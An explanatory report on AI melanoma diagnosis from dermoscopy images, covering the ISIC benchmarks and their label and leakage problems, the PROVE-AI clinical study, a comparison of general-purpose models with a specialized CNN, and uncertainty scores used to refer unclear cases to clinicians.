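# Referring uncertain AI melanoma diagnoses to clinicians: evidence from the ISIC dermoscopy benchmark

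## How does an AI read a dermoscopy image for melanoma?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can use a magnified photograph of a spot on the skin to estimate the probability that it is melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to cause death. The models are more reliable on some images than on others, and several methods can measure how uncertain a model is about each image. A clinic could therefore use the model's diagnosis for clear cases and refer uncertain ones to a clinician. Whether patients would benefit depends on how well clinicians judge the referred cases and how many mistakes the model makes on the rest.

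### Melanoma and its diagnosis

Melanoma begins in melanocytes, the pigment-making cells in the lower part of the epidermis (the outer layer of the skin). It accounts for a small percentage of skin cancers but up to 75% of skin cancer deaths (Dinnes, Deeks and colleagues, *Dermoscopy, with and without visual inspection, for the diagnosis of melanoma*). Worldwide, there were about 331,700 new cases and 58,700 deaths in 2022 (*Towards Accurate Breslow Measurements*, 2026).

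At first the malignant cells stay within the epidermis, a stage called melanoma in situ. Once they grow into the dermis, the layer beneath, the melanoma is invasive and can spread through the lymphatic system and the blood. Pathologists measure how far the deepest invasive cell lies below the upper epidermis, a distance called the Breslow thickness. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Models for Estimating Breslow Thickness from Dermoscopic Images* (2026) describes how this thickness determines the width of skin that surgeons remove around the tumour and whether they sample a lymph node.

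The main argument for detecting melanoma early is that survival falls sharply once it spreads. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, a summary of US cancer registry data, gives a five-year relative survival (survival after setting aside other causes of death) of 100.0% for melanoma that has not spread, 76.0% for melanoma that has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34.0% for melanoma that has reached distant parts of the body. Treatment of the last group has improved, and the American Cancer Society (2026) reports that its five-year survival has risen from 16% in the mid-1990s to 35% now, but this is still far below the rate for melanoma found before it spreads.

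These figures probably overstate the benefit of early detection somewhat. In SEER's data, the rate of new diagnoses rose from 8.8 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 28.3 in 2023, while the death rate barely changed, from 2.1 to 2.0. More sun exposure and better treatment could explain part of that pattern. But some of the extra diagnoses are presumably of tumours that would never have killed anyone, and counting them raises the survival rate for localized disease.

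Dermoscopy is the examination of skin through a lit magnifying lens. A layer of fluid between lens and skin, or a polarizing filter, cuts surface glare so that structures beneath the surface become visible. Clinicians have learned to name these structures, which *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as pigment networks, dots, globules, streaks, blood vessels, and white or blue-gray areas. Finger-like projections at the edge and shiny white structures point strongly to melanoma. Irregular pigmentation appears in more melanomas than these two features do, but also in more harmless lesions.

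Dermoscopy helps clinicians find melanomas. Cochrane's *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin* (2018), which summarizes a review of 104 studies, gives an example of 1,000 suspicious lesions, 120 of them melanomas. If clinicians wrongly suspect 176 harmless lesions with each method, they find 91 of the melanomas by eye and 110 with dermoscopy. Nearly all the studies took place in clinics that receive referred patients, so the gain in a family doctor's office is less certain.

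Ten melanomas in that illustration still go undetected. Early melanomas are the most likely to be missed because they can be small, lack the typical structures or look like a nevus (an ordinary mole). Pham and colleagues cite an analysis of melanomas that doctors found by photographing moles over time. In 59.2% of them, the usual signs of melanoma had not yet appeared, and only a side-by-side comparison of old and new images revealed the tumour. A classifier that receives a single photograph cannot make that comparison.

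To find out whether a lesion is melanoma, a doctor removes some or all of it and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. This examination, called histopathology, is the reference standard for diagnosing melanoma. It shows the cells and how deep they have gone, which a surface image cannot. But it requires cutting the patient, and doctors already perform dozens of unnecessary biopsies for each melanoma they find, according to *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023), a report on the PROVE-AI trial of an algorithm in the clinic.

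Histopathology is the best available test for diagnosing melanoma, but pathologists can still disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists independently examined tissue from 792 suspicious lesions. All eight gave the same diagnosis in 53.5% of cases, and at least five agreed in 90.9%. For melanoma in situ, all eight agreed in only 10 of 73 cases. AI developers train and score models against the pathologist's diagnosis, so some of a model's apparent errors on early melanoma may be errors in that diagnosis.

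### From pixels to a decision

In the PROVE-AI study, Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE, the algorithm that won the 2020 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs a public archive of skin images and competitions based on it. The study covered 603 lesions, from 435 patients, that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy, so each of the algorithm's scores could be compared with a tissue diagnosis.

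The dermatologist chose the most representative dermoscopy image of the lesion, and a study member uploaded it with the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location on the body. The image is a grid of pixels, each described by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network, the usual type of model for this task, passes small grids of weights, called filters, across these numbers. A filter gives a high output wherever the patch beneath it matches its pattern, which in the early layers might be an edge or a dot. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns.

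The neural network learns its filters from diagnosed images, without a programmed description of features such as a pigment network. During training, the software runs the neural network on an image, measures how far the output is from the known diagnosis, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the gap. After many thousands of images, the filters respond to whatever visual patterns best separated the diagnoses in the training set, whether or not a dermatologist would recognize them.

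The last layer produces one raw number for each possible diagnosis. The softmax function raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total, giving positive scores that add up to one. With raw numbers of 2 for melanoma and 3 for not melanoma, the melanoma score is e² / (e² + e³), or about 0.27. Softmax doesn't guarantee that 27% of lesions with that score are melanomas, even though the score looks like a probability.

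ADAE repeats this process with 90 networks. It has 18 models, four of which also use the patient's details, and five versions of each model, trained on different portions of the data. Each network processes eight rotated and flipped copies of the image, because the diagnosis should not depend on how someone held the camera. The software averages the eight results, takes the logarithm, and averages again across the 90 networks. The result is a single number that is always below zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more the image resembles the melanomas in the training set. The process took less than a minute.

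The model classifies a lesion as melanoma if its score is at or above a threshold, and as not melanoma if the score is below it. Before their study began, Marchetti and colleagues set the threshold at the value that had detected 95% of the melanomas among the 2020 challenge's test images. In the clinic, 410 of the 603 lesions scored above it, including 92 of the 95 melanomas and 318 of the 508 other lesions.

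### Measuring how good the calls are

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the model classifies as melanoma, and specificity is the share of other lesions that it classifies as not melanoma. In PROVE-AI, sensitivity was 96.8% (92 of 95) and specificity was 37.4% (190 of 508).

Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, because the model catches more melanomas, but reduces specificity, because it also raises more false alarms. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) reports results for the same algorithm at eight German university hospitals, with a threshold meant to catch 85% of melanomas instead of 95%. Sensitivity was 92.2% and specificity was 67.3%. The patients and cameras also differed, so the change cannot be attributed entirely to the threshold. Still, each pair of sensitivity and specificity figures describes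 a model at only one threshold.

AUC does not depend on any one threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen lesion that is not melanoma. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. ADAE's AUC in PROVE-AI was 0.857, so the melanoma had the higher score in about six of every seven such pairs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUC value shows a model is useful, because AUC doesn't account for the consequences of each kind of mistake.

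The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a lesion with an 80% chance of being melanoma would then show 0.8%. The scores would be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities would not match observed frequencies. Among lesions to which a well-calibrated model gives a 10% probability, about one in ten turns out to be melanoma. Van Calster and colleagues show that a model can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. In their example, a model for ovarian tumours had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, but the number of cancers was 23% higher than its probabilities implied.

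Unlike these measures, the positive and negative predictive values show how likely a result is to be right, which is what a patient would ask on hearing it. The positive predictive value is the share of melanoma calls that are correct, and the negative predictive value is the share of not-melanoma calls that are correct. Both depend heavily on how common melanoma is among the lesions the model examines.

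Take 10,000 lesions, of which 200 are melanomas, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls melanoma | 180 | 1,960 | 2,140 |
| Model calls not melanoma | 20 | 7,840 | 7,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model finds 180 melanomas, misses 20 and raises 1,960 false alarms. A melanoma call is right 180 times out of 2,140, or 8.4% of the time. A not-melanoma call is right 99.7% of the time, which is close to certainty for any single patient, even though the model misses one melanoma in ten. The 99.7% figure is so high only because 98% of the lesions were harmless to begin with.

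Accuracy, the share of all calls that are correct, is misleading for the same reason. It is 80.2% here, but a program that called every lesion harmless would score 98% and find no melanomas.

A model's predictive values also depend on how common melanoma is among the lesions it assesses. Across the in-person studies in the Cochrane review, the share of lesions that were melanoma ranged from 1% to 41%, with a median of 12%. At 12%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a positive predictive value of 38% and a negative predictive value of 98.3%. At 41%, they give 76% and 92%. A predictive value from a specialist clinic therefore cannot simply be applied to a general practice, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is unlikely.

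The model raises 1,960 false alarms while finding 180 melanomas, or about eleven for each melanoma found. Whether that is too many depends on how one weighs an unnecessary biopsy against a missed cancer. Marchetti and colleagues express this trade-off as a probability: a doctor who would biopsy any lesion with at least a 5% chance of melanoma is treating one missed melanoma as equal in harm to 19 unnecessary biopsies. For that doctor, the model's melanoma calls are worth acting on. A doctor who sets the threshold at 10% accepts only nine unnecessary biopsies per melanoma, and by that standard, biopsying every lesion the model calls melanoma would do more harm than biopsying none. Van Calster and colleagues argue that this medical judgment should determine the threshold, rather than whichever value maximizes a statistic.

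### A third answer

With a single threshold, two lesions with nearly the same score can get opposite diagnoses if one falls just above the threshold and the other just below. The simplest remedy is to use two thresholds. The model classifies lesions that score above the upper threshold as melanoma and those below the lower one as not melanoma, and it refers those in between to a clinician.

The third answer is a refusal, which means the model gives no diagnosis because its uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. Here, uncertainty means a score in the middle band, though there are more elaborate ways to compute it. Referral is the next step, in which the clinic sends the case to a clinician to decide. Retained cases are those where the model's own diagnosis stands, and coverage is their share of all cases. If the model refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 lesions, it retains 8,000 and its coverage is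 80%.

In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tested refusing uncertain cases on 5,920 ISIC images, using models that distinguished all malignant lesions, not just melanomas, from other lesions. Their best-ranking model had an error rate of 7.4% on all the images, which fell to 2.5% when they excluded the 20% with the highest uncertainty. No clinician examined the excluded images.

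## What is the ISIC benchmark, and what do its scores measure?

Koole and colleagues tested refusal on images from ISIC, which also supplies the images for much of the research on AI and skin lesions. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) cites a survey of 177 papers on software that outlines skin lesions, of which 168 used at least one ISIC dataset. A model's score on an ISIC dataset depends on the model, but also on which lesions the dataset contains and how doctors diagnosed them. Many of the harmless lesions in the ISIC datasets looked so harmless that nobody biopsied them, and the best-known ISIC algorithm does much worse when these lesions are removed.

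### The archive and the dermoscopy challenges

The archive held 12,086 images in March 2016, according to *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*. Abhishek and colleagues report that by 2025 it held over 1.2 million, including more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images. ISIC counts over 500,000 public images of all kinds, most of which are probably the small crops it released for its 2024 challenge. The images come from hospitals in several countries, which used many different cameras.

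ISIC ran a dermoscopy challenge every year from 2016 to 2020. It published a set of images with their diagnoses for teams to train on, withheld the diagnoses for a second set, and ranked the teams by how well their models predicted the withheld diagnoses. The table gives the sizes of both sets of images for the diagnosis task, mostly from ISIC's download page.

| Year | Training images | Test images | Task | Ranked by |
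|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 379 | Benign or malignant | Average precision |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 600 | Melanoma, seborrheic keratosis or nevus | Mean AUC |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 1,512 | Seven diagnoses | Balanced accuracy |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 8,238 | Eight diagnoses, plus "unknown" | Balanced accuracy |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 10,982 | Melanoma or not | AUC |

Seborrheic keratosis is a harmless warty growth that can look like melanoma. Average precision is the positive predictive value averaged across thresholds. Balanced accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly within each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

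The winning algorithms scored high on melanoma alone. Marchetti and colleagues report an AUC of 0.928 for the top-ranked algorithm of 2018 and 0.949 for that of 2019. ADAE, which they later tested in the clinic, won in 2020 with 0.949. These scores don't show whether the algorithms improved, because the test images changed each time. When Marchetti and colleagues ran ADAE on the 2018 and 2019 test images, it scored 0.932 and 0.970. ADAE's scores varied more across the three test sets than the winners' scores did across the three years.

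The 2019 challenge partly tested how models handle diseases they weren't trained on. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 "unknown" images among the 8,238 in the test set, about a quarter, and the training set had no such category. The entrants' models were less accurate on these diseases and on unfamiliar kinds of image.

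In 2020 ISIC and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) returned to the single question of whether a lesion is melanoma, but grouped the images by patient so that a model could compare a lesion with others on the same person. SIIM reports that 3,314 teams made 102,544 submissions. With that many attempts, some will do well on a test set by luck. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* (2025) explains that the organizers guarded against this by computing the final ranking on a private portion of the test images. The same paper calls the test set a convenience sample, meaning images the six contributing centers happened to have rather than a random sample of their patients.

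Teams can still submit to the 2020 task. In September 2026 the best AUC on ISIC's live ranking was 0.949, the same score ADAE got six years earlier. Perhaps the remaining errors come from wrong diagnoses or uninformative photographs, which no model could overcome. Strong teams may also have stopped submitting, since the live ranking has only 36 teams.

### The 2024 challenge

The 2024 challenge contained no dermoscopy, so its scores are weak evidence of how well models read dermoscopic images. ISIC (2024) aimed to imitate the lower-quality photographs that people take when no dermatologist is present. Software cut a 15 mm by 15 mm square around every lesion in three-dimensional photographs of patients' whole bodies. ISIC released 401,059 of these crops for training, and the test set had about 500,000 more from other patients. The task was to find skin cancers of any type.

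The ranking used a partial AUC, which counts only the part of the curve where sensitivity is above 80%, on the reasoning that nobody would use a screening tool that missed more than 20% of cancers. A perfect model scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02, compared with 1 and 0.5 for an ordinary AUC. Wizwand's *Melanoma Detection on ISIC Kaggle Challenge 2024 (Private)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists the winning score as 0.1726. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 0.86, the model's average specificity at sensitivities above 80%.

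### MILK10k

ISIC's newest dermoscopy set is harder than the earlier ones. *MILK10k* (2025) describes 5,240 lesions from five centers, each with one dermoscopic image and one ordinary close-up. The lesions cover 48 diagnoses, including skin inflammation and cancers without pigment. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) estimates that fewer than 1% of the people in this set or the 2020 set have dark skin.

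ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* is a separate test on 479 lesions whose diagnoses are not public. A model gives each lesion a probability in each of eleven categories, and any probability of 0.5 or more counts as a positive prediction. The benchmark ranks models by macro F1, the unweighted average of their F1 scores in the eleven categories. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is low if either is low. Because the average is unweighted, doing badly on a rare category lowers a model's score as much as doing equally badly on a common one.

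Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *JI-ADF*, compared nine methods. For the best, a model that combines both photographs with the patient's details, they report a macro F1 of 0.505 and an accuracy of 93.0% on the same predictions. Each lesion belongs to just one of eleven categories, so a program that answered no for every category would be right on ten of the eleven, an accuracy of 90.9%. The model's accuracy is only about two points higher, and its average sensitivity is 53.6%.

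The choice of metric can even change which model is best. Nguyen and colleagues tested a simpler version of their model that ranked lesions better than the full version, with an AUC of 0.882 against 0.866, but had a lower macro F1, at 0.457. With the cutoff at 0.5, the two had the same accuracy, but the full version's average sensitivity was 53.6%, against 43.8% for the simpler one. Refusal depends on the values of the probabilities as well as their order, so a good AUC alone does not make a model a good candidate for it.

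### How rare melanoma is in the 2020 set

The 2020 training set has 33,126 images, of which 584 (1.8%) are melanomas. If 5% of the other images get a high score, that is about 1,600 images, nearly three times the number of melanomas.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many lesions a researcher would have to confirm by pathology to detect a one-percentage-point change in melanoma prevalence, and how far AI predictions on other images could reduce that number. They trained three simple models on 8,609 of the 2020 images, which at the overall rate would include about 150 melanomas, and tested them on 19,427 others. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, but the squared correlation between predictions and diagnoses, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was below 0.05 for every model. Using the best model's predictions reduced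 the number of confirmed lesions needed from 1,334 to 1,296, a reduction of less than 3%.

The models were basic, and a better one would have saved more. But the result shows why a model can have a respectable AUC on the 2020 set and still make predictions that are nearly useless for some purposes. The rarity of melanoma also matters when testing refusal on these images, because in a small test set the measured sensitivity depends on a few melanomas. The 2016 test set had 75 melanomas, so each one accounted for 1.3 percentage points of sensitivity.

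### Where the diagnoses come from

ISIC (2020) states that histopathology confirmed every malignant diagnosis in the 2020 set. Benign diagnoses were based on histopathology, expert agreement, or follow-up, in which a doctor watches a lesion over time and sees no worrying change. The 2016 set also mixed histopathology with expert consensus. In MILK10k, doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions, so a much smaller share of its diagnoses relies on consensus.

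A large dataset would be hard to build without consensus labels. Removing thousands of ordinary moles just to label them reliably would be unethical, and a dataset without ordinary moles would not resemble what clinicians see. But consensus labels have two drawbacks.

Errors in the labels that experts assign without a biopsy run in one direction. If experts mistook an early melanoma for a mole and nobody removed it, the dataset labels it benign. A model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct, and a model that correctly suspects melanoma is scored as raising a false alarm. Follow-up catches some of these cases, but a slow-growing melanoma can look stable for a while.

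The other drawback probably affects scores more. Experts can agree from a photograph alone mainly when a lesion is easy to diagnose, so the benign lesions without a biopsy are generally the ones that least resemble melanoma. Almost any decent model will rank them below the melanomas.

Pathologists cannot confidently classify some growths of pigment cells as benign or malignant, even under the microscope, and use terms such as "atypical melanocytic proliferation" for them. The diagnoses that ISIC lists for the MILK10k Benchmark include no such term among the moles or the melanomas, so the benchmark does not test models on these borderline lesions. Their absence makes the diagnoses less ambiguous and the test presumably easier, but it also means the benchmark lacks some of the lesions that would most warrant referral.

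Marchetti and colleagues kept borderline lesions in PROVE-AI. Two dermatologists read each pathology report without knowing the algorithm's score and decided whether to count the lesion as melanoma, and a third settled any disagreement. The 28 lesions finally classified as atypical proliferations counted as not melanoma. ADAE scored 89% of them above its threshold, and these counted as false positives. The study's images are now in the ISIC archive, where the entry for one of the atypical proliferations gives the two-way label as "benign" and the more detailed label as "Indeterminate". A developer who downloads only the two-way label will train a model to treat that lesion as benign.

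### Duplicates and shared images

A test is supposed to measure how well a model diagnoses lesions it has not seen. If a photograph is in both the training set and the test set, the model can get it right by recognizing it. Suppose a model diagnoses 80% of new images correctly, and 100 of the 1,000 images in its test set were also in its training set. If it gets all 100 of those right, its score rises to 82%, even though it is no better at diagnosing new patients. Including a different photograph of a lesion from the training set has a similar but weaker effect.

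Some images repeat within and across the yearly ISIC sets, so developers can end up testing a model on images it was trained on. The 2020 training set contains duplicates, which ISIC lists so that developers can remove them. HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Vienna and Queensland, was the training set for the 2018 diagnosis task and then part of the training set for 2019. Anyone who trains on the 2019 images and tests on HAM10000 is testing on training data. Abhishek and colleagues found that 3,886 of the 14,967 images in their own collection, also drawn from the ISIC archive, had appeared in earlier challenges.

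The official test sets avoid most of these problems, but ISIC has not released the diagnoses for the 2019 and 2020 test images, so researchers who want to do more than submit predictions often split the public training images themselves. The 2020 training images come from only 2,056 patients, about 16 images each, and a random split would put images of the same patient in both the training and test sets, so Chen and colleagues split them by patient. Overlap with earlier archive images is easier to avoid with MILK10k, because ISIC gives the earlier identifier of any lesion whose dermoscopic image was already in the archive.

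Leaked images could distort a test of refusal more than an ordinary test. A model is likely to be both right and confident about images it was trained on, so it would retain most of them, and the error rate on the retained cases would look lower than it should.

### PROVE-AI: from the benchmark to the clinic

PROVE-AI is the most direct check on whether an ISIC score predicts performance on patients. The ADAE algorithm's AUC was 0.949 on the 2020 ISIC test set and 0.857 on the study's 603 lesions. This means that, given one melanoma and one other lesion, the algorithm ranked the melanoma lower about 5% of the time on the benchmark and 14% of the time in the clinic.

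ADAE's score was lower in the clinic because the lesions tested there did not include those that nobody had thought worth a biopsy. When Marchetti and colleagues calculated its AUC on only the part of the 2020 test set that had histopathology, it was 0.854, practically the same as in the clinic. The algorithm therefore carried over to new patients very well, and the lower score was not a result of its having adapted to the benchmark's images.

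A drop of this size is plausible because AUC is an average over pairs of one melanoma and one other lesion. Suppose that 70% of the other lesions in the test set had no biopsy, and that ADAE ranked the melanoma above them 99% of the time. For the remaining 30%, which had a biopsy, it did so 85.4% of the time. The overall AUC would then be 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.854, or 0.949. The 70% and 99% are invented, but they show that many easy lesions can raise an AUC from about 0.85 to about 0.95 without the model getting better at the hard ones.

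The threshold also worked in the clinic. Marchetti and colleagues wanted it to catch 95% of melanomas, and it caught 96.8% (95% confidence interval 91.1% to 98.9%). Histopathology had confirmed all the melanomas in the 2020 set, as it had in the clinic.

The specificity of 37.4% somewhat understates the algorithm's performance. Its 318 false alarms included all 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which are other types of skin cancer, and about 25 of the atypical proliferations. Few doctors would regret biopsying those lesions. The remaining 270 or so false alarms were for harmless lesions.

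Specificity also varied widely between groups. It was 46% in people under 65 and 24% in older people, 50% for lesions up to 6 mm across and 17% for larger ones, and 60% on skin without visible sun damage and 33% on skin with it. In effect, the algorithm was most useful for small moles on younger people and of little use for large spots on older, sun-damaged skin. The average age of a clinic's patients could affect its results as much as its choice of software.

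The study's sample was narrow. All the patients came from one cancer center's clinics in New York and New Jersey, 96% of them were White, and one dermatologist contributed 389 of the 603 lesions. Almost all the melanomas were early, with 49 of the 95 in situ and only two of the invasive ones at least 1 mm thick. To check whether the doctors had enrolled only certain kinds of lesion, Marchetti and colleagues also tested ADAE on 408 lesions that the same doctors had biopsied during the study period but not enrolled. Its AUC on these was 0.862, with a sensitivity of 100% (25 melanomas) and a specificity of 34.7%, all close to the main results.

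This check covers only selection among biopsied lesions. The study included no others, so there is no tissue diagnosis for lesions that the dermatologists examined and left alone. The sensitivity of 96.8% therefore applies only to melanomas that a dermatologist had already chosen to biopsy. Any melanomas among the lesions left alone did not look suspicious to a specialist, and they may not look suspicious to an algorithm either.

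The same selection affects the comparison with doctors. Before seeing ADAE's score, dermatologists with a clinical focus on skin cancer estimated the probability of melanoma for each lesion. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.780, well below the algorithm's 0.857 and slightly above the 0.758 for lesion diameter alone. The dermatologists' small lead over diameter understates their skill, because they had already set aside the harmless lesions and the study measured only how well they ranked the rest. ADAE did rank those difficult lesions better than the dermatologists, but both would have had a much higher AUC over all the lesions the dermatologists saw in a day.

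After seeing the score, the dermatologists gave a new estimate and said what they would do if they could change their plan. Their AUC rose to 0.816. They would have skipped the biopsy for 175 lesions (29%). Of these, 171 were not melanoma. The other four were invasive melanomas, all assessed by the same dermatologist. ADAE had flagged three of the four, but the dermatologist would still have decided against a biopsy. The fourth scored below ADAE's threshold. No patient was harmed, because the biopsies went ahead as planned.

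### General-purpose models on MILK10k

ADAE performs only one task, but many people now show photographs of their skin to general-purpose AI models, which have not had the same training on dermoscopy. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) tested two of the most capable models available that October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

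Lynch drew 200 lesions from MILK10k, all with histopathology: 30 melanomas, 50 other skin cancers, 20 actinic keratoses (rough patches that can turn into cancer), 50 moles and 50 seborrheic keratoses. Each model received both photographs of a lesion but no information about the patient. It had to choose one of the six diagnoses or answer "unsure". It also had to state whether the patient could safely go home without treatment or follow-up.

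For comparison, Lynch used Inception v3, a convolutional neural network that Google published in 2015, and trained it further for about twenty minutes on 68,011 images from the ISIC archive. Lynch had first removed the 200 test lesions and every other photograph of the same lesions or patients, which rules out the kind of leak described above.

| Correct first choice | Inception v3 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
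|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 lesions | 125 (62%) | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) |
| 30 melanomas | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| 50 moles | 37 | 16 | 33 |
| 50 seborrheic keratoses | 26 | 13 | 6 |

The overall gap is too large to be luck, but the gap on melanoma, 13 against 11 out of 30, is only two lesions and could be. The older network also had an advantage because it learned from the same archive that supplied the test, and probably from many of the same clinics and cameras. The result shows that a small amount of specialized training helped more on this task than a much larger model's general ability, but not that the network would keep its lead on photographs from somewhere else.

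None of the three would be safe as the only judge of a suspicious lesion, and their ranking depends on what one counts. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed basal cell carcinoma in 75 lesions when only 25 had it, and 14 of those 75 were melanomas. Those 14 diagnoses were wrong, but a doctor who acted on them would still have investigated a suspected cancer. Of the 17 melanomas that Inception v3 got wrong, it called eight moles and six seborrheic keratoses, which are both reasons to send a patient home. If a doctor had followed only the first-choice diagnosis, at least 22 of the 30 melanomas would have received further care with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 16 with Inception v3. GPT-6 Astra would also have raised many more false alarms, because it recognized only 16 of the 50 moles.

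## How does a model flag a case as uncertain?

A model flags a case as uncertain, and withholds its diagnosis, when the image's uncertainty score exceeds a set threshold. A good score is higher for images the model gets wrong than for those it gets right. Developers can compute the score from a single prediction, from the disagreement among several predictions, or from how much the image differs from the training images.

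### Scores from a single prediction

The simplest score uses the highest class probability, which is the probability of the diagnosis the model chose. In the earlier softmax example, this is 0.73 for "not melanoma", so the uncertainty is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed this score as the baseline for judging other methods. It also showed that the probability, read alone, is a misleading measure of the chance that the model is right.

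Predictive entropy uses the probabilities of all the diagnoses:

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the probability of diagnosis c, and the sum runs over all diagnoses. With two diagnoses, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one has a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when each has a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 give 0.84 bits.

For a two-way diagnosis, both scores rank lesions in the same order, so a model that refuses the most uncertain 20% refuses the same lesions with either score. With more diagnoses, the rankings can differ, and both scores can be misleading. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between melanoma and mole for one lesion, and equally among four harmless diagnoses for another. The entropy is 1 bit for the first lesion and 2 bits for the second, even though the second needs no treatment whichever diagnosis is right. Adding up the probabilities of all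 the malignant diagnoses before computing the score avoids this problem.

Both scores also peak at a probability of 0.5, which may be far from where the decision is hardest. For a doctor who would biopsy any lesion with at least a 5% chance of melanoma, the hardest decisions are at about 5%, where the entropy is only 0.29 bits. A better rule for that doctor is to decline to classify lesions whose melanoma probability falls within a band around 5%, with a width that depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

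### Scores from repeated predictions

Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and deep ensembles all repeat a prediction using different versions of the network or image, then compare the results. The comparison helps show how much the prediction depends on chance differences in training or in how the image was taken, which a single prediction can't show.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same image through the network several times with different units switched off, and compute the entropy of the average probabilities.

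Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, ran each HAM10000 image through their model ten times. Averaging the ten passes raised accuracy across seven diagnoses from 81.35% to 83.59%, and all ten took less than a tenth of a second. Entropy, the uncertainty score, was generally higher for wrong diagnoses than for right ones. It was least helpful for melanomas, where the difference was not statistically significant.

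The repeated passes can also contradict the ordinary prediction. *MelanomaNet* (Ilyosbekov, 2025) shows a melanoma that the model classified with 100% confidence, although the entropy over ten dropout passes was 0.76, high enough for the system to flag it. A probability of 1 means an entropy of 0, so the two numbers cannot come from the same set of probabilities. The confidence figure presumably came from a pass with dropout off.

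In test-time augmentation, the model makes a prediction for each of several slightly rotated, cropped or recolored copies of the image. If a slightly different crop changes the diagnosis from mole to melanoma, the original diagnosis was not secure. Combalia, Hueto and colleagues tested this on the 2018 and 2019 ISIC images in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2020), running the model 100 times on each image with altered copies, dropout or both. The resulting scores helped to predict the model's errors. ADAE also uses altered copies, but it reports only their combined score, which discards the differences among them.

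To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting weights, and average their probabilities. The networks learn somewhat different filters, so their predictions tend to differ more on lesions whose classification the training images left unclear. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and the average may be only slightly more accurate. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.938 for a five-network ensemble and an average of 0.935 for its individual networks in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. The stronger reason to use an ensemble for refusal is that developers can measure how much its networks disagree.

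### Ambiguous images and gaps in training

A model can be uncertain because the image does not contain enough information to decide, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. More training images would not help in this case. A model can also be uncertain because it has learned too little about the kind of lesion shown. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training images could reduce it.

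Suppose an ensemble of five networks assesses two lesions.

| | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma probabilities | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.50 |
| Average probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.999 bits | 0.502 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.498 bits |

The entropy of the average is the same for both lesions. Mutual information separates them by subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks:

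Mutual information = H(average probability) − average of H(each network's probability)

For lesion B, the predictions of 0.05 and 0.95 each have an entropy of 0.286 bits, those of 0.10 and 0.90 each have 0.469 bits, and the prediction of 0.50 has 1 bit. These entropies average 0.502 bits. The networks' mean prediction is 0.50, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the difference of 0.498 bits is due to disagreement between the networks.

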